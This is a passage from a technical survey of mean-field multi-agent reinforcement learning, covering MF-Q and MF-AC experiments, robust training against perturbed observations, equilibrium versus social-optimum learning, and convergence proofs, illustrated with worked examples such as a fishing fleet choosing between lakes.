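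If each of 1,000 drivers had its own actor and critic, plus a target copy of each, there would be 4,000 networks. Shou and Di argue that training so many would be intractable. Sharing reduces the number to four. Their actor has a single hidden layer of 32 units, so storing thousands of copies would be easy. The larger benefit of sharing is that up to 1,000 drivers supply transitions to the same network at each time step, whereas a driver with its own network would have to learn only from its own trips.

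Sharing assumes that all drivers have the same options and the same reward function, and it forces drivers in the same situation to follow the same probabilities. In Shou and Di's model, a driver observes only their zone and the time, so drivers in the same zone at the same time can spread out only by random choice. Their pseudocode picks the actor's preferred move whenever it does not explore, which would send all of those drivers the same way. Their worked example instead samples from the actor's probabilities, so the drivers can split.

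In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave all agents a shared critic, which also received a vector identifying the agent, but each agent kept its own actor. Agents with identical information could then settle into different roles.

### Learning from old experience

In a mean-field method, reusing old transitions does little harm to the critic. Conditioning the critic on the mean action protects it from changes in the other agents' policies much as conditioning on the full joint action would, provided the mean action captures everything that matters about those agents.

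Old data causes more trouble for the actor because the policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the current policy, while the stored actions came from earlier ones. Updating on stored actions therefore gives extra weight to actions that were more likely under those earlier policies. The usual remedies are to reweight each stored action by how much more or less likely it has become, or to draw a fresh action from the actor and use the critic to evaluate it. The pseudocode for MF-AC draws fresh actions, but Shou and Di's pseudocode includes neither correction.

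Sampling a new action from an agent's current policy does not update the mean action stored in the replay buffer. Shou and Di give a two-driver example with a \$7 request in one zone and a \$3 request in another. If the smaller fare is raised to \$4 and the other driver picks each zone with equal probability, entering the \$7 zone is worth \$5.25 on average (\$7 alone, \$3.50 when both enter), and entering the other is worth \$3. If the other driver then switches to always entering the \$7 zone, the values become \$3.50 and \$4. An actor trained on the stored mean actions would still learn to enter the \$7 zone, even with a perfect critic, because those actions come from the other driver's old policy.

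The error depends on how quickly policies change and how long the buffer keeps data. Yang and colleagues' experiment with the shared critic used a buffer of a million entries and updated the networks after every 500 new ones, so the oldest entries could be 2,000 updates old. The rewritten battle code avoids the problem by discarding its data, but it has to simulate more.

### The 2018 experiments

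Yang and colleagues tested their methods on three problems, and the mean action helped in all of them. The actor-critic version had weaker results than MF-Q.

The first was Gaussian Squeeze, the earlier problem of picking numbers from 0 to 9, where the shared reward depends on the total $x$:

$$G(x) = x\, e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

The reward peaks at about 423, when the total is near 445. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q and MF-AC with four baselines: independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions with a record of good rewards, and MAAC, a version of MADDPG for discrete actions. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned to reach good totals, but all four baselines failed to learn. MF-Q learned faster than MF-AC.

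The smallest case was hardly a test, because 100 agents choosing at random total about 450, which already earns around 98 per cent of the maximum reward. Random choices total about 2,250 with 500 agents and about 4,500 with 1,000, and at those totals the reward is smaller than $10^{-33}$. To earn a high reward, the agents have to lower their average choice to about 0.9 or 0.45 respectively, but the reward gives no indication of this to a learner whose early choices are close to random.

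Yang and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to noise from the other agents' exploration, which the mean action condenses into a few numbers. MAAC's failure is consistent with this explanation. Its critic received every agent's action, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure, though the vanishing reward may have contributed.

The Ising experiment used only MF-Q, on a 20-by-20 grid of spins that earn more when they match their neighbours. According to the notes with Yang and colleagues' published code, the program kept its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. A temperature setting controlled how randomly the spins chose. At low temperatures nearly all the spins lined up, and above a critical temperature near 1.2 this alignment broke down. A standard simulation that used the true energy function gave almost the same curve.

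If the interaction strength is 1, as in Yang and colleagues' small illustrative example, the exact critical temperature for an infinite grid with these rewards is about 1.13. The classical mean-field approximation from physics, which replaces the neighbours with their long-run average, gives 2. MF-Q avoids this error because each spin responds to its own neighbours' most recent actions. The learned values were least accurate near the critical temperature, where patches of aligned spins keep forming and breaking up.

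The third problem was a battle between two armies of 64 agents on a 40-by-40 grid. Agents received a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one, and small penalties for moving, attacking empty squares and being hit. Yang and colleagues trained four methods by self-play for 2,000 rounds and then had them fight each other. They left out MAAC because its critic needs a fixed number of agents, and agents die during a battle.

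MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat a plain actor-critic method. These are the cleanest comparisons in the study because the methods in each pair differ mainly in whether they use the mean action. But independent Q-learning, which ignores the other agents' actions, did far better than MF-AC. Yang and colleagues report the same ranking with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

They offer three explanations:

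- Q-learning trained on shuffled data from a replay buffer, which may have kept learning stable.
- Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and this optimism may help an agent find a good response while the others are still changing.
- On-policy methods reach the best policy only if they explore enough and their choices gradually stop being random.

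The third explanation fits the settings that Yang and colleagues report. The Q-learning methods lowered their exploration rate from 1.0 to 0.05 during training, whereas the actor-critic methods used a fixed temperature and a constant bonus for randomness. The second explanation is harder to accept. In the GitHub rewrite, one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, a standard way to reduce overestimation. If the original code did the same, Q-learning had less optimism to benefit from. Yang and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. But the choice of learning algorithm can evidently matter more than whether the critic takes the mean action as input.

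### Corrupted observations

Only the actor runs after training, so a trained agent chooses its actions from its observation alone. Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, slightly altered agents' observations in the ways that would most change their actions. Agents trained with MF-AC then stopped advancing together and began attacking empty squares.

Their method, RoMFAC (robust mean-field actor-critic), adds a penalty to the actor's objective. For each state $s$, let $z$ be the actor's most likely action. Gradient steps then search a small range of altered states $\hat s$ for the one that makes $z$ least likely. The penalty is

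$$L_{\text{act}} = \max_{\hat s}\; -\log \pi_\theta(z \mid \hat s, \bar a).$$

If the actor still gives $z$ a probability of 0.9 after the worst alteration, the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability drops to 0.2, the penalty is 1.6. The actor's training now minimises $-J + \mu L_{\text{act}}$, where the weight $\mu$ sets the balance between reward and robustness. The critic needs no protection because it does not run during a battle. (Zhou and Liu's formulas give the actor the mean action as an input, although their pseudocode, like that for MF-AC, uses only the state.)

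A large weight $\mu$ from the start makes training unstable, and a small one has no effect. Zhou and Liu therefore train with $\mu = 0$ until the policy is stable, then raise $\mu$ gradually to its upper limit, reset it to zero and repeat, for three cycles in all.

They tested the result in the 64-against-64 battle, where the opposing army used a plain actor-critic method and had clean observations, and in a game in which 32 predators chase 64 prey. Over 50 battles per setting, the winning rates were:

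| Agents with corrupted observations | MF-AC | RoMFAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 100% |
| 16 | 24% | 86% |
| 32 | 0% | 88% |
| 64 | 0% | 90% |

In the pursuit game, the predators' average total reward under MF-AC fell from about 3,670 with clean observations to about 1,090 with all 32 predators affected. With RoMFAC, it fell only from about 3,840 to 3,710.

RoMFAC also won more often when nothing was corrupted, so robustness does not explain all of its lead in the battle. Zhou and Liu suggest that the repeated cycles help agents discover new behaviour. A version with a single cycle won only 52 per cent of battles with clean observations. But each cycle adds training rounds, and the two versions otherwise had nearly the same settings, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training. The tests altered observations using the same kind of search as in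 training, so they do not show how RoMFAC would cope with ordinary sensor faults.

Zhou and Liu prove that a game with worst-case corruption of this kind may have no Nash equilibrium. They also prove that an agent's maximum loss from corruption of its own observations is proportional to how far that corruption shifts its action probabilities. The penalty is meant to keep that shift small.

### Making the distribution a third learner

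None of the methods so far trains the mean action, which results from the agents' actions. An infinite population has no finite list of agents to average, so an algorithm has to represent the population in some other way. *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (Zhou, Zhou and Hu, 2025) treats the distribution of the population over states as a third object that evolves together with the actor and the critic.

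In this setting, time is continuous and an agent's state $x$ moves with a drift $b$ that depends on its action, plus random noise. Each agent minimises a cost that includes a running cost $f$. The actor $\alpha(t,x)$ gives the action at each time and state, and the critic $G(t,x)$ estimates the slope of the expected future cost with respect to the state. The distribution of agents' states at time $t$ is $\mu_t$. The "flow" in the title is a set of equations for how the actor, critic and distribution change over training time $\tau$, which is separate from the time $t$ inside the game.

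The actor changes in the direction that lowers the immediate cost plus the effect of the agent's movement on its future cost:

$$\partial_\tau \alpha = \beta_a\, \nabla_\alpha \big[-f(t,x,\mu_t,\alpha) - G(t,x)\cdot b(t,x,\mu_t,\alpha)\big].$$

If the action is the agent's velocity and effort costs $\alpha^2/2$, the gradient is $-\alpha - G$. It is zero when $\alpha = -G$, so the agent moves towards lower future cost, and moves faster where the slope of that cost is steeper.

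The critic moves towards the true slope for the current actor and distribution. That slope is unknown, so the algorithm simulates paths and tests the critic on them. If the critic is accurate, the realised cost of a path equals the expected cost at its start plus the effect of the random shocks along the way. $G$ determines the size of that effect, and the critic's loss is the squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

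The distribution moves towards the one that the current actor would produce. A common way to do this is to mix the old and new distributions. If the whole population is at position 0 and the new distribution puts everyone at 4, mixing them equally leaves half at 0 and half at 4. Zhou and colleagues instead pair each old position $x$ with a new position $T(x)$ so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, and move it part of the way:

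$$x \;\leftarrow\; (1 - \beta_\mu \Delta\tau)\, x + \beta_\mu \Delta\tau\, T(x).$$

Moving halfway in the same example puts everyone at 2. The speed $\beta_\mu$ sets how far the population moves in each training step of length $\Delta\tau$. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used $\beta_\mu = 1.5$ and, at least when comparing speeds, $\Delta\tau = 0.5$, so each position covered 75 per cent of the distance. Speeds close to zero gave much worse results, while all the tested speeds above 0.5 converged about equally well.

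The learning speeds of the actor ($\beta_a$), the critic ($\beta_c$) and the distribution ($\beta_\mu$) stay in fixed proportion. Many earlier algorithms need learning rates on different timescales, which Zhou and colleagues say are hard to tune. Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the equilibrium when the distribution updates slowly enough and the critic updates fast enough relative to the actor, under assumptions that include a unique equilibrium.

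A neural network represents the population distribution through the gradient of its log-density, a technique from image-generating models. Each training iteration updates this network, draws a sample population from it, simulates agents under the current actor and moves the sample towards the simulated agents. It then updates the critic, then the actor. The actor trains on points spread evenly over the region around the population, so it also learns what to do in places that agents rarely visit.

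Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three models. The first, a model of banks that borrow and lend, has an exact solution. After 18 minutes of training on one graphics card, the expected cost was within 0.05 per cent of the true value and the actions had a relative error of 2.5 per cent. In a model of traders selling off their holdings, the errors were 1.5 and 3.7 per cent. The third model describes birds flocking in three dimensions, with six numbers for position and velocity. It has no exact solution, but after three hours of training the results closely matched an earlier numerical solution.

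These are small problems with smooth costs, and the algorithm needs formulas for the costs and for how actions affect movement, because the actor's update differentiates both. MF-AC needs only a simulator that returns rewards and new states.

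## What the learners settle on: an equilibrium or a social optimum

An algorithm that updates a policy, its value estimates and a population distribution together can converge to either a mean-field equilibrium or a social optimum, the best outcome a planner could arrange for everybody. Which one it reaches depends on whether the updates treat the population distribution as given or as something the policy changes.

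### Two problems with the same ingredients

Let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be the expected return of one agent that follows policy $\pi$ in a population with distribution $\mu$, and let $\mu^\pi$ be the distribution that results when everybody follows $\pi$. In the definition used by Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, a mean-field equilibrium is a policy $\hat\pi$ and a distribution $\hat\mu$ that meet two conditions (stated here with rewards, where they use costs):

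1. Best response: $J(\hat\pi;\hat\mu) \ge J(\pi;\hat\mu)$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. Consistency: $\hat\mu = \mu^{\hat\pi}$.

The best-response condition treats the crowd as fixed while the agent optimises. Consistency then requires the optimised policy to produce that same crowd. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, like the starting time in the meeting example, because the best response to the crowd reproduces the crowd.

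Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this condition:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^\pi) - J(\pi;\mu^\pi).$$

It is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

The planner in mean-field control instead maximises $J(\pi;\mu^\pi)$. The function $J$ is the same as in the game, but the distribution now changes with the policy.

The distribution normally changes over time, and the best policy changes with it. Angiuli and colleagues simplify this by using the long-run distribution. The agent then joins a population that has already settled, so its policy does not need to depend on time.

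### The part of the gradient that a selfish actor drops

Suppose each boat in a very large fishing fleet chooses every morning between a near lake and a far lake. If a share $m$ of the boats goes to the near lake, each boat there earns $10 - 8m$. A boat at the far lake earns 4 however many others are there. All boats use the same policy of picking the near lake with probability $m$.

| Share at the near lake | Near-lake earnings | Far-lake earnings | Average | Exploitability |
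|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 7 | 4 | 5.125 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The equilibrium is at $m = 0.75$, where both lakes give the same payoff. The social optimum is at $m = 0.375$, which maximises the average payoff $m(10-8m) + 4(1-m)$. As the fleet moves from the optimum to the equilibrium, exploitability falls to zero, and so does the gain from having a second lake, because every boat ends up with the 4 it could have earned at the far lake. A falling exploitability curve during training is therefore evidence that learning is approaching an equilibrium, but not that anyone is better off.

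The gradient shows why a learner moves this way. In a one-step game, the average reward when everybody follows a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$W(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a,\mu_\theta),$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the distribution of actions that the policy produces. The parameters appear twice, so the product rule gives two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta W = \underbrace{\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a,\mu_\theta)}_{\text{own choice}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \sum_b \frac{\partial r(a,\mu_\theta)}{\partial \mu(b)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(b)}_{\text{everybody's shift}}.$$

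The own-choice part is the policy gradient that MF-AC uses, because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ and the action value in a one-step game is the reward. An actor that treats the mean field as a given input never computes the shift part. For the fleet, the own-choice part is $6 - 8m$ and the shift part is $-8m$. At $m = 0.5$ they are $+2$ and $-4$, so a selfish actor sends more boats to the near lake, although the average would rise if fewer went. Its policy stops changing at the equilibrium, where $6 - 8m = 0$, whereas the full gradient is zero at the optimum.

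Dropping the shift matters even in a large population, because one agent's small effects on many others add up. Suppose 50 of 100 boats are at the near lake. A boat that switches there from the far lake gains 1.92 but lowers the earnings of each of those 50 boats by 0.08, a total loss of 4. In a larger fleet, each boat loses less but more boats are affected, so the total stays the same.

The shift part vanishes if an extra agent does the same harm or good wherever it goes, because the policy then cannot change the total. It also causes no problem in a finite team whose members all receive the team's reward, as in Yang and colleagues' Gaussian Squeeze, because each agent's reward already includes its effect on the others. Rewarding every boat with the fleet's total catch would also solve the problem here, but each boat would then have to detect its own small effect in the noise from 99 others.

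### Two learning speeds

Angiuli and colleagues found a way to aim at either solution without computing the missing part. Their method keeps a table $Q$ of action values and an estimate $\mu$ of the population's distribution over states, and updates both at every step:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \rho_\mu\,\big(\mu P^{Q,\mu} - \mu\big), \qquad Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \rho_Q\,\big(y(x,a) - Q(x,a)\big).$$

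Here $\mu P^{Q,\mu}$ is the population distribution one step later if everybody took the best action according to $Q$. The target $y$ is the usual one from Q-learning, with the population held at $\mu$. The learning rates $\rho_\mu$ and $\rho_Q$ set how fast $\mu$ and $Q$ change.

If $Q$ learns much faster, the population estimate is nearly fixed while $Q$ converges, so $Q$ becomes the value of the best response to that population. The estimate then moves slowly towards the population that this response produces. This loop defines an equilibrium. If the population estimate learns much faster, it adjusts to every small change in $Q$, so the values are always learned against the population that the current policy produces. This resembles the planner's problem, in which the policy and the population change together.

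An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, tested this on a problem with an exact solution. An agent moves along a line with some random noise and pays a cost at each moment:

$$\tfrac12 a^2 + 0.25\,(x - 1.5m)^2 + 0.5\,(x - 0.6)^2 + 5m^2.$$

Here $a$ is the agent's velocity, $x$ its position and $m$ the population's average position. One agent cannot change $m$, so the term $5m^2$ does not affect a selfish agent's choice, while a planner wants $m$ near zero. Solving both problems gives an average position of 0.8 at the equilibrium and about 0.05 at the optimum.

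An and colleagues ran the method for 140,000 episodes at several ratios of $\rho_Q$ to $\rho_\mu$. It reached the equilibrium at a ratio of 200 ($\rho_Q = 0.02$, $\rho_\mu = 0.0001$) and the social optimum at a ratio of 0.0002 ($\rho_Q = 0.0001$, $\rho_\mu = 0.5$). Ratios of 10, 1 and 0.1 gave value functions between those of the two solutions, so a badly chosen ratio can produce a policy that solves neither problem. An and colleagues did not identify what these runs converge to.

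They also proved a bound for fixed learning rates. Under conditions on how strongly the population affects transitions, the distance to the nearest resting point of the updates shrinks by a constant factor per step until an error proportional to $\rho_Q$ remains. There may be several resting points, and the bound does not determine which one the method approaches. An and colleagues illustrate how the relative speeds of the updates can determine this, using a toy system that replaces the table and the distribution with single numbers, $Q$ and $\mu$. The system has stable resting points at $(Q,\mu) = (1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. From every starting point shown, it went to $(1,0)$ when $Q$ moved 1,000 times faster than $\mu$ and to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ when the speeds were reversed.

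### Why speed alone is not enough

The toy system has the same resting points at any learning speeds, and the ratio of the speeds only selects which one it reaches. The same is true of the updates for $Q$ and $\mu$ above, which stop only when both brackets are zero. At that point, $Q$ holds the best-response values against $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that this best response produces, so the two form a mean-field equilibrium by definition. With exact updates and a single distribution, the learning speeds can therefore select among equilibria but cannot make a social optimum a resting point unless it is also an equilibrium.

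Angiuli and colleagues' argument for the planner's case relies on a different target for $Q$. To evaluate action $a$ in state $x$, it uses the distribution that would result if everybody in state $x$ took action $a$. In the test by An and colleagues, the method reached the optimum with one distribution, probably because it estimated the population from the agent's own visits. Each update moves the estimate a fraction $\rho_\mu$ of the way towards the agent's current position before the cost is computed. At $\rho_\mu = 0.5$, the agent's own position makes up half of the average position $m$ in its cost, so the $5m^2$ term affects its choices after all. At $\rho_\mu = 0.0001$, that share is one ten-thousandth.

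To prove convergence, Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024) wrote two algorithms instead of one in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, because they found that the planner's version has to keep a separate population distribution for every pair of state and action. The equilibrium algorithm follows a single agent and a single distribution. The control algorithm follows one simulated agent per pair $(x,a)$, which takes action $a$ whenever it is in state $x$ and otherwise follows the current policy. The pair's distribution is estimated from the states that agent visits. The learning speeds still have to be in the right order. On the grid that An and colleagues used, with 41 positions and 41 velocities, the control algorithm would need 1,681 agents and as many distributions.

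Evaluating one action at a time for everybody in a state also has a limit. It compares only policies under which all agents in that state act alike. The fishing fleet has a single state, so the comparison would be between everybody at the near lake, earning 2, and everybody at the far lake, earning 4. It would send every boat to the far lake, although a split fleet earns 5.125 on average. (In these models agents respond to where others are and not to what they do, but the same problem arises wherever the best plan is for agents in one state to split up.)

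### Actor-critic versions for continuous spaces

A table of values and a list of probabilities work only for a limited number of states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Infinite Horizon Mean Field Problems in Continuous Spaces* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with neural networks. An actor outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action, and a critic estimates the value of each state. A third network represents the population through its score, the gradient of the logarithm of the population's density, as in the method of Zhou and colleagues.

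The score points towards places where the population is denser. To draw a sample from it, the algorithm uses Langevin dynamics, which starts from an arbitrary point and repeats

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\, s(x) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, z,$$

with a small step size $\epsilon$ and fresh random noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution. For a population that itself has a standard normal distribution, the score is $s(x) = -x$, so each step pulls the point slightly towards zero while the noise spreads it out again. After many steps the two effects balance, and the point behaves like a random member of the population.

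At each time step, the algorithm updates the score network using the agent's current state and draws a set of samples from it. The environment uses these samples as the crowd when it computes the agent's reward and next state. The critic then updates as usual, and the actor's update uses the gap between the critic's target and its estimate as the advantage. The score's training loss can be computed without the true score, because integration by parts removes it from the formula. However, each update is noisy because it uses only one state from a distribution that is still changing.

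There are now three learning speeds to order. In either case, the critic must learn faster than the actor, because the actor can improve only if the critic's value estimates are reasonably accurate.

| Solution | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | population | actor | critic |
| Social optimum | actor | critic | population |

The 2025 study supports these orderings with tests on problems that have exact solutions, and with an argument based on the assumption that each network settles while the slower ones barely change. It uses one population estimate in both cases, so the objection about resting points also applies to its control version.

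In *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (November 2025), Fouque, Laurière and Zhang changed the algorithm so that they could prove it converges. They replaced the score network with a weighted list of the states the agent has visited, which represents the population. Each new state enters the list with weight $\rho$, and the weights of the older states are multiplied by $1-\rho$. In many applications only the population's average matters, and the algorithm can then update that average directly.

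For control, they divided the state and action spaces into bins and gave each bin its own simulated path, distribution and critic. This is the continuous counterpart of keeping one distribution per state-action pair. When a path enters its bin's range of states, it takes the action at the middle of the bin's range of actions. One more path, with its own distribution, trains the actor. In a two-dimensional test, the binned algorithm identified the planner's population distribution much better than the 2025 algorithm with the score network, as expected from the argument about a single distribution. However, the number of bins grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With two position and two velocity coordinates, ten intervals per coordinate already require 10,000 critics.

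### Gradients that include everybody's shift

The alternative to tuning speeds is to compute the missing part of the gradient. Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, derived the exact gradient for problems with several time steps and a finite set of states. One term is the ordinary REINFORCE estimate. The missing terms account for how a shift in the population changes rewards directly, and how it changes the agents' movements, as well as their choices if the policy responds to the population.

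A simulator that returns only rewards and new states is not enough to compute the last two terms, because they need derivatives with respect to the distribution. Meunier and colleagues estimate them by randomly altering the distribution that enters the rewards and transitions and observing the effect. In the fishing game, the policy could stay at $m = 0.5$ while the simulator computes earnings as if the share were 0.45 or 0.55. The near lake would then pay 6.4 or 5.6, a slope of $-8$, and multiplying by the half of the fleet that is there gives the missing $-4$. Meunier and colleagues alter the logarithms of the probabilities, so that the result is always a valid distribution, and prove that the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the alterations shrink. Their method, MF-REINFORCE, also has to estimate how the distribution at each time depends on the policy's parameters. It needs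 a simulator that accepts an altered distribution, so it cannot learn from a real crowd.

Bayraktar, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control*, split the gradient into the same two kinds of effect in continuous time. Their critic takes an individual's position and the population's distribution as separate inputs. They use it to compute one advantage for the individual's own movement and another for the population's movement, and the actor's update adds the two. They obtain the critic by solving an equation that contains the rules of motion, so the method applies only when those rules are known. They tested it on a model of risk in a banking system and on a two-dimensional model of a crowd whose members avoid each other.

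Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies*, removed the need for known rules and allowed rewards to depend on what others do as well as where they are. In that setting, if every agent explores by adding noise to its actions, the distribution of actions changes, and so does the environment the agents are trying to learn about. They therefore use a deterministic policy, under which the distribution of states determines the distribution of actions, and add exploration noise only when collecting data. Their gradient contains the usual derivative with respect to the agent's own action and an extra term for the change in the population's actions. They tested the method on a flocking problem and on a group of traders who all sell at once and depress the price.

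A planner can also treat the whole population as a single agent whose state is the distribution itself. Carmona and Laurière develop this view in detail. Ordinary Q-learning then applies, because there are no other agents to behave unpredictably. But the state space is large even on a coarse grid. If every share must be a multiple of 0.1, a population spread over 5 places has 1,001 possible distributions, and one spread over 10 places has 92,378.

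The social optimum is also an equilibrium of a different game, in which each agent's reward includes the effect of its choice on everybody else. In that game, the near lake's reward is $10 - 16m$ instead of $10 - 8m$. This equals 4 at $m = 0.375$, so selfish boats would settle at the social optimum. This is a potential game, meaning that every agent's incentives are slopes of one common function, here the average reward. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) shows that gradient descent on a mean-field control problem converges, under very general assumptions, to an equilibrium of the associated potential game. If the average reward has several peaks, that equilibrium may be at a lower one, so a planner who follows the full gradient is not guaranteed the best policy either.

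### Whose goal each solution serves

The equilibrium is the solution when each agent pursues its own goal. It is the right target for predicting what independent drivers or traders will do, and an adviser can recommend an equilibrium policy without enforcing it. The control solution suits whoever is responsible for the total, such as a company that owns every vehicle in a fleet, but it works only if the agents follow instructions. At the fishing optimum, a boat sent to the far lake earns 4 and could earn 7 by ignoring the instruction.

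Some methods come with guarantees for both the social optimum and the equilibrium. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) train a generative model on recorded trajectories to produce plans for thousands of agents. They train it to maximize average reward and bound how far its plans fall short of the maximum. Separately, they prove that the resulting policy is an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of agents. No policy for the fishing fleet can come close to both goals, because the optimum has an exploitability of 1.875 and the equilibrium earns 1.125 less than the optimum on average. Both guarantees can be tight only where the optimum is nearly an equilibrium. Li and colleagues also bound the difference between the two goals, but only for monotone games, in which agents are on the whole discouraged from joining the crowd.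 The fishing game is monotone, so monotonicity does not eliminate the difference.

Ownership can also fall between the two cases. If two companies each own half of the boats, each considers the losses its boats cause one another but not those they cause its rival. Each sends half of its fleet to the near lake, and the average is 5, between the planner's 5.125 and the equilibrium's 4. Mean-field control games describe populations of many such groups, which cooperate internally and compete with one another. Both the 2025 algorithm with the score network and the binned one have versions for these games, and Fouque and colleagues extend their convergence proof to these versions.

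## When learning provably reaches an equilibrium, and when it does not

Learning may not converge to an equilibrium even when its updates are aimed at one. Every convergence proof for mean-field learning also relies on restrictions on the game, which exclude many ordinary games.

### The theorem for mean-field Q-learning

Yang and colleagues published a convergence theorem along with their two algorithms in 2018. It covers only MF-Q, so MF-AC has no guarantee of its own. It also concerns a table of action values for a finite number of states, not the neural networks that fought the battle game. Under three assumptions, the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium of the full game:

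1. Every agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
2. Agents keep exploring, but their policies become greedy in the limit, so that each agent ends up always taking the action with the highest value.
3. In every state and at every moment of training, the stage game has an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

The stage game is the one-shot game in which each agent's payoffs are its current action values. At a global optimum, every agent gets its highest possible payoff. At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating, and no agent loses if the others deviate. The third assumption gives MF-Q a single target value for each agent, because all global optima give an agent the same payoff, and so do all saddle points. Without this assumption, a game with several equilibria usually has several values that an agent could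 learn.

The fishing example violates the assumption that every equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point, even with only two boats. A boat alone at the near lake earns 6, two boats there earn 2 each, and a boat at the far lake earns 4. One boat at each lake is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching. It is not a global optimum, because the boat at the far lake earns less than 6, and it is not a saddle point, because the boat at the near lake loses if the other joins it. The only other kind of equilibrium, in which both boats choose at random, is also neither. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and report that learning converged in practice without it.

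A second problem lies inside the proof. In MF-Q, neighbours' choices depend on one another through the mean action, and the proof requires this loop to settle at a single point. Agents choose with a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher values more likely:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(Q(a)/T\big).$$

Choices are nearly random at a high temperature $T$ and become greedy as $T$ approaches zero. The loop provably settles if $K/(2T) < 1$, where $K$ bounds how much an agent's value can change when the agent changes its own action. The proof therefore needs $T$ to stay above $K/2$, while the second assumption requires it to fall to zero. The main text obscures this conflict with the phrase "sufficiently low temperature $\beta$". But $\beta$ multiplies the action values in the formula for the policy, so it is the inverse of $T$, and a low $\beta$ means a high temperature.

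The convergence proof requires a temperature $T$ above $K/2$, which is too high for agents to choose the better action reliably. The values of two actions differ by at most $K$, so at such temperatures an agent picks the better one less than 88.1 per cent of the time, whatever $K$ is. In the Ising experiment, a spin that agrees with all four neighbours earns 2 and would earn $-2$ after flipping, so $K$ is 4 and the proof requires a temperature above 2. Below about 1.2, nearly all the spins lined up. They can line up in either direction, so the loop has two resting points instead of one.

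The temperature condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the conflict leaves a gap in the proof but does not show that MF-Q fails. The proof has another gap because it compares two sets of actions while holding the mean action fixed, even though the mean action changes from one round of the loop to the next.

### Linear-quadratic games

Stronger convergence guarantees exist for games with more structure, such as linear-quadratic games. In these games, an agent's next state is a linear function of its state, its action and the population average, and its costs are quadratic in the same quantities. The best policy is then linear too, so an actor has only a few numbers to learn.

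The problem on which An and colleagues tested two learning speeds is of this type. Without the effort cost and the noise, an agent that expects the average position to be $m$ minimises $0.25(x-1.5m)^2 + 0.5(x-0.6)^2$, which puts it at

$$x = 0.4 + 0.5m.$$

If everyone expects an average of 0, everyone goes to 0.4. If they then expect 0.4, they go to 0.6, and after that to 0.7 and 0.75. The distance to the equilibrium at 0.8 halves each time. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that Fu and colleagues proved that an actor-critic method converges at this kind of constant rate when it learns linear-quadratic games without knowing their rules.

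Linear-quadratic structure alone does not make repeated responses converge. If the agents in the example wanted to be at 4 times the average position instead of 1.5 times, each would go to $0.4 + 1.33m$. There would still be an equilibrium, at $-1.2$, but repeated responses would move away from it because every change in the average would lead to a larger one.

### Contraction and its price

The same idea applies to games in general. Let $\Gamma(\mu)$ be the population that results when everybody plays a best response to the population $\mu$. An equilibrium is a population with $\Gamma(\mu) = \mu$. The map $\Gamma$ is a contraction if, for some constant $c$ below 1 and all populations $\mu$ and $\nu$,

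$$\lVert \Gamma(\mu) - \Gamma(\nu) \rVert \le c\, \lVert \mu - \nu \rVert.$$

The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and applying $\Gamma$ repeatedly leads to it from any starting point. In the linear-quadratic example, $c$ is 0.5.

With a finite number of actions, a small change in what the population does can abruptly change the best response. If 74 per cent of the fishing fleet is at the near lake, every boat's best response is the near lake, and at 76 per cent it is the far lake. If every boat keeps switching to its best response, a fleet starting from either figure moves back and forth between the lakes forever and never reaches the equilibrium at 75 per cent.

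Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bench-MFG*, a collection of test games, that no interesting game with finitely many states and actions is a contraction. Their example of a contractive game has two places and two actions, stay and switch. Agents dislike crowds, but the penalty for switching exceeds any gain from avoiding a crowd, so everyone always chooses to stay. In each step an agent also has a 10 per cent chance of landing in a random place, which leaves half the population in each. $\Gamma$ is a contraction here only because its output is always the same.

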